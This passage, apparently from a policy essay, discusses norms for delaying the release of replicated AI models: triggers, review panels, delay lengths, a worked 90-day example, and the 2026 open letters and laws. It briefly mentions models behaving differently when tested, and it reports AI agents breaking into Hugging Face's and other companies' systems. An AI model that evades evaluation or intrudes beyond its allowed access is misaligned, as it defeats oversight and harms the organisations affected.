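In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues compared such measures with policies in biology, computer security and nuclear technology. They cite evidence that checklists reduce fatal complications in medicine, but warn that a questionnaire achieves much less if researchers fill it in as a formality. They also found that companies usually had stricter internal rules than universities, but rarely published them. One exception was a policy that Leahy and others described in 2022, under which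 staff learned about sensitive work only if they needed to. Leahy, who had planned three years earlier to release his copy of GPT-2 to everyone, helped decide which colleagues could know about a result.

These efforts gave researchers practice in thinking about harm, but they mostly concerned papers and a laboratory's own discoveries. A student with a copy of somebody else's model could not learn from any of them whether to wait, whom to contact or how long the wait could last.

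### What should start a delay

Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) that rethinking publication norms means answering at least five questions. Researchers already choose how much detail to publish, whether to provide a working system and how widely to publicise it. A rule about delays needs to be as specific, starting with which models it covers.

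The simplest trigger for such a norm is a request from the original developer. The replicator then doesn't have to test anything, which protects the public if the replicator would have tested badly, as Leahy did. But any company could make such a request to keep competitors off the market.

A limit on the number of parameters is easy to check, but parameter count is a poor guide to ability, as the failure of Leahy's full-size model showed. The Partnership on AI suggested risk levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Work would get closer scrutiny if, for example, it made some activity vastly easier on a large scale or helped people impersonate others. These criteria reflect the danger better, but reviewers will disagree about borderline cases.

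Testing for the feared ability is more precise than setting a size limit. Suppose developers publish 200 models a year, of which two are seriously dangerous. A size limit that covers half the models would delay about 100, nearly all of them harmless. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would delay about 12. It would also miss a dangerous model about once every five years, and more often if models learned to behave differently when tested.

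Requiring two of these triggers together seems best. The developer would have to ask for the delay and name the harm it fears, and a test would have to show that the copy has roughly the ability in question. A company then could not stop a weak copy simply by objecting, and a replicator would have to measure his model before deciding what to do with it.

### Who should judge, and for how long

The original developer knows its model best, but it may profit from the delay. Wasil and colleagues proposed that each laboratory set up a review board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The members could skim most papers and approve them within minutes. At 2022 publication rates, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to need a full review. Such a board can work quickly and see confidential material, but its members depend on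 the company for their jobs. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation if they opposed a release the leadership wanted.

Outsiders have more independence, and researchers may be more willing to accept their judgement. In the 2019 survey, respondents rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, their trust in various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the Partnership on AI scored 1.89. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military 0.73.

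An outside panel would be hard to staff, because qualified reviewers are already short of time and many would need to be paid. The American biosecurity board that advised on the bird flu papers could only make recommendations, and according to Wasil and colleagues, some scientists have said they would have published regardless of its advice. A panel for AI would also need members from several countries. Otherwise, researchers replicating models abroad could reasonably regard it as another country's regulator.

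A long delay gives testers and defenders more time, but the Partnership on AI warns that researchers will resent reviews that can't keep up with the field. Resentment is especially damaging to a norm because people who break it then get sympathy instead of disapproval. A short delay with a fixed end, as in computer security, avoids much of this resentment. But if the end date can never move, a panel that has just found a serious danger can't delay the release. The panel could be allowed to extend the delay once, if it publishes its reasons.

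Wasil and colleagues suggest a different way to end a delay, which they call *responsive release*. A team records its work in a private, time-stamped repository and explains why it is waiting. It publishes when another team publishes something similar, or when a set period runs out. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing the law.

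This largely solves a problem that Weisskopf and Breit faced with fission, because a researcher can wait without losing the date of his discovery. It also turns the substitute argument into a rule, since he may publish once a substitute exists but not because he expects one. However, the least cautious team then decides when everyone publishes, and somebody has to judge whether its work is similar enough. The researcher who waits may also lose some credit, since Wasil and colleagues expect the two teams to share the citations and press coverage.

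Replicators also need a way to appeal, because panels make mistakes and circumstances change during a delay. But if a replicator could keep trying panels until one agreed, the most permissive panel would decide every case. One appeal, to people who took no part in the original decision, is a reasonable compromise. Wasil and colleagues would let researchers argue that the benefits of publication, for example to safety research, outweigh the risks.

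### Safety research and honest mistakes

If safety researchers can't study a model while its release is delayed, much of the delay is wasted. Biologists have combined secrecy with research. When scientists found a new form of a highly lethal nerve toxin, they left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but shared the sequence with colleagues developing an antitoxin.

Computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to label information by how far recipients may pass it on. The labels run from white, which anyone may see, through green and amber to red, which is for the recipient alone. Someone who replicates a model could similarly give a few groups the weights and give others only an interface.

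Each additional recipient could leak the weights. Strict vetting reduces this risk but tends to favour people at famous institutions. In 2019 it might well have excluded a self-taught undergraduate in Munich. Access through an interface lets a panel admit less established researchers at lower risk, but those researchers can't study the model's internal workings.

A developer that asks a replicator to wait could also offer research access to the original model, which is probably better than the copy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons similarly agreed not to seek them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues think restrictions on AI would be easier to accept if leading laboratories shared whatever is clearly safe.

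A publication norm should also protect researchers who disclose risks. The Partnership on AI strongly advises reviewers not to judge a paper only by the dangers its authors admit. Otherwise, an author who described a serious risk might be rejected while one who kept quiet was accepted. The Partnership also advises researchers to discuss consequences in proportion to the importance of their work, but acknowledges that some might play down their contribution to avoid the effort.

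*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) notes that delaying or withholding a publication already damages researchers' reputations and deprives them of follow-up work. Mockery after a false alarm makes this worse, but a developer that faces no consequences for false alarms may raise them for commercial reasons. Judging a request for delay by the evidence people had when they made it avoids both problems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) proposed that researchers write down a project's expected results and social effects before starting it. When a worry proves unfounded, a developer has a good defence if it recorded the worry before training the model and then tested for it, but not if it refused to say what it feared.

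### One replication under such a rule

Suppose the field adopts this rule. A researcher who replicates a withheld model tests her copy for the harm the developer has named. If the copy scores closer to the withheld model than to the best public one, she privately notifies the developer and an independent panel of five, then waits 30 days before releasing it. The panel can extend the wait once, to 90 days, by majority vote. She may appeal once, and safety researchers get access in the meantime. The panel can ask her to wait longer than 90 days only if it has new evidence of a specific danger and sets another date.

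A company fears attacks, so it has withheld a model that finds 60 of 100 known software flaws in a standard test. The best public model finds 25. A doctoral student rebuilds the withheld model on donated chips, and her copy finds 52.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | She registers a cryptographic hash of the weights, which fixes the date of her work, and notifies the developer and the panel |
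| 14 | Two testers, working separately, get scores of 50 and 55. Five security teams start using the copy through an interface |
| 30 | Defenders have repaired 30 of the 80 serious flaws found so far. The panel votes 4–1 to extend the delay and publishes its reasons |
| 40 | A new public model scores 38, and she appeals. The appeal fails because her copy is still closer to the withheld model |
| 90 | Defenders have repaired 74 of the 80 flaws. The panel has no new evidence of danger, so she publishes the weights with credit from day 0 |

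The outcome depends on details that a replicator in 2019 had to guess at. If her copy had scored 12, as a failed replication might, she would have known about the failure before announcing the copy to thousands of people, and she could have published it at once. If the new public model had scored 45, her appeal would have succeeded.

As that last case shows, a series of public models scoring 38, 45 and 52 could approach the withheld model's 60 in steps that each look small. The panel could prevent this by keeping the same baseline for a year, but that would delay some models whose abilities were already public.

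Publishing on day 90 also carries some risk, because attackers could use the copy on software that no defender had checked. Under the rule, people still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable, but they do so on a known date and with test results.

The student could still break the rule and upload the weights on day 1, but her colleagues could then say exactly which step she had skipped. The researchers who condemned GPT-4chan could not do this because their field had no norms for deploying such models, as they had to concede.

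### Conferences, hosts, funders and donors of computing

Researchers are more likely to follow a rule if it applies at a step they can't easily skip. Conference papers still bring jobs, grants and prestige, so a conference could ask anyone presenting a replication whether they had notified the original developer. Conferences have little influence over companies, where research may never go through academic review, or over people who only want to publish weights.

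Hosting sites distribute the weights themselves. Hugging Face improvised its access restrictions on GPT-4chan during a public argument, but a site with a written rule could withhold a flagged model from the moment of upload. The objections are that uploaders may move to a less careful site and that a hosting company's staff have no special ability to judge biological or security risks. If the site applied an independent panel's decisions, its staff would not have to judge those risks, but uploaders could still go elsewhere.

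Funders can act before the research begins. In 2021 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence started requiring every project it funded to get approval from an ethics board first. At that stage researchers can change their plans easily, but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

Donors of computing power resemble companies that make synthetic DNA. Some of those companies check that a customer seems legitimate and that the order doesn't encode a dangerous pathogen, following US guidance from 2010 that remains voluntary. A donor could likewise require recipients to notify the original developer. In 2019, by contrast, the head of Google's programme asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. That might have spared Google some bad publicity, but it would have made it harder for anyone to object in time.

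### The open letters of July 2026

*Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company could consider a model too dangerous to release openly while another published it with minimal evaluation.

The field's public statements in summer 2026 did little to settle the matter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". According to Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter. Reports that the White House might ban Chinese open models had also alarmed companies using them.

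The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that 235 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence could take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

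A day later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* remarked that some of the same laboratories had championed openness days before. OpenAI had signed Microsoft's letter, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

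The two positions are compatible, since a person can want small, cheap models to be open and the most powerful ones to develop more slowly. Microsoft's letter itself mentions reserving frontier-scale ability for frontier problems. But neither letter specifies which models a replicator should withhold.

Both letters also mainly show what people think others ought to do, and the experiments on norms suggest that such opinions have limited influence when people behave differently. The employees' signatures did not commit their employers to anything. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the list of signatories from the day it appeared, when 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. An anonymous signature adds to the total, but nobody can later check whether the signer acted on it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights that same month, which gave other developers a very visible example of release.

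There was also some visible restraint. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI was forced to pause its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A pause after an embarrassing accident is weaker evidence of a norm than a pause beforehand would be.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out that companies and countries can only slow down together if they can verify that the others are doing so. Withholding weights is easier to verify in one respect, because anyone can see when weights have appeared online, while outsiders can't easily see how fast a company is training. But outsiders can't see how many groups have a copy and are holding it back, so a public register of decisions to withhold would help.

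### What law can do that a norm cannot

The US government restricted model releases more forcefully that summer than any professional norm had. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had prompted the restrictions, so OpenAI had to postpone the model's general release and offer limited tiers of access instead. A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

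Law can restrain a company that doesn't care what other developers think. It can also assure a cautious company that its rivals face the same restriction. This creates an empirical expectation, the belief that others will comply, which letters and surveys do not provide. Bicchieri adds that legal rules are usually much more specific than social norms about whom they cover, when they apply and what the penalties are.

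The government's procedure lacked some of these advantages. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If officials keep their criteria secret, a developer can't predict which models they will stop, and other researchers can't learn from the decisions. American researchers expressed low trust in the military in 2019, which suggests that many would be reluctant to accept a security agency's judgement without seeing its reasons.

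Legislators have proposed more explicit powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have let the government suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Congress had not passed it or its main rivals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Several states already had frontier AI safety laws. AI agents had hacked real companies that summer, and the lead sponsors of three of the state laws called these incidents a warning shot in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

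National laws mostly apply only within a country's borders. American officials delayed closed models from American companies, and weeks later a Chinese company published the weights of a model that was nearly as capable. Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using such models wouldn't stop criminals, who can download the files. He thought safety testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since that is in its own interest.

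A badly drafted law can encourage publication. Export controls generally exempt information that is in the public domain, and Wasil and colleagues warn that companies may publish sensitive work to free it from the controls.

A norm can spread across borders without a treaty, and researchers can change it within weeks when a new danger appears. They can also reward people for following it, which states don't usually do for people who obey a law. Colleagues can praise a student who waits to release a model, cite her work and offer her a job.

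Law can make such a norm easier to keep. In 2015 Congress gave companies some legal immunity when they share information about cyber threats, and similar protection could let competing laboratories compare test results without fear of being sued. Norms can also help lawmakers see which rules researchers find workable. When the National Institutes of Health wrote its rules for recombinant DNA, it could build on the conclusions of the Asilomar conference.

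Even a good law would leave a gap. Amodei praised proposals to test the most capable models and entirely exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would spare small developers a heavy burden, but it might well also cover a student who rebuilds last year's withheld model. Only a norm would then give her a reason to tell anyone before publishing it.
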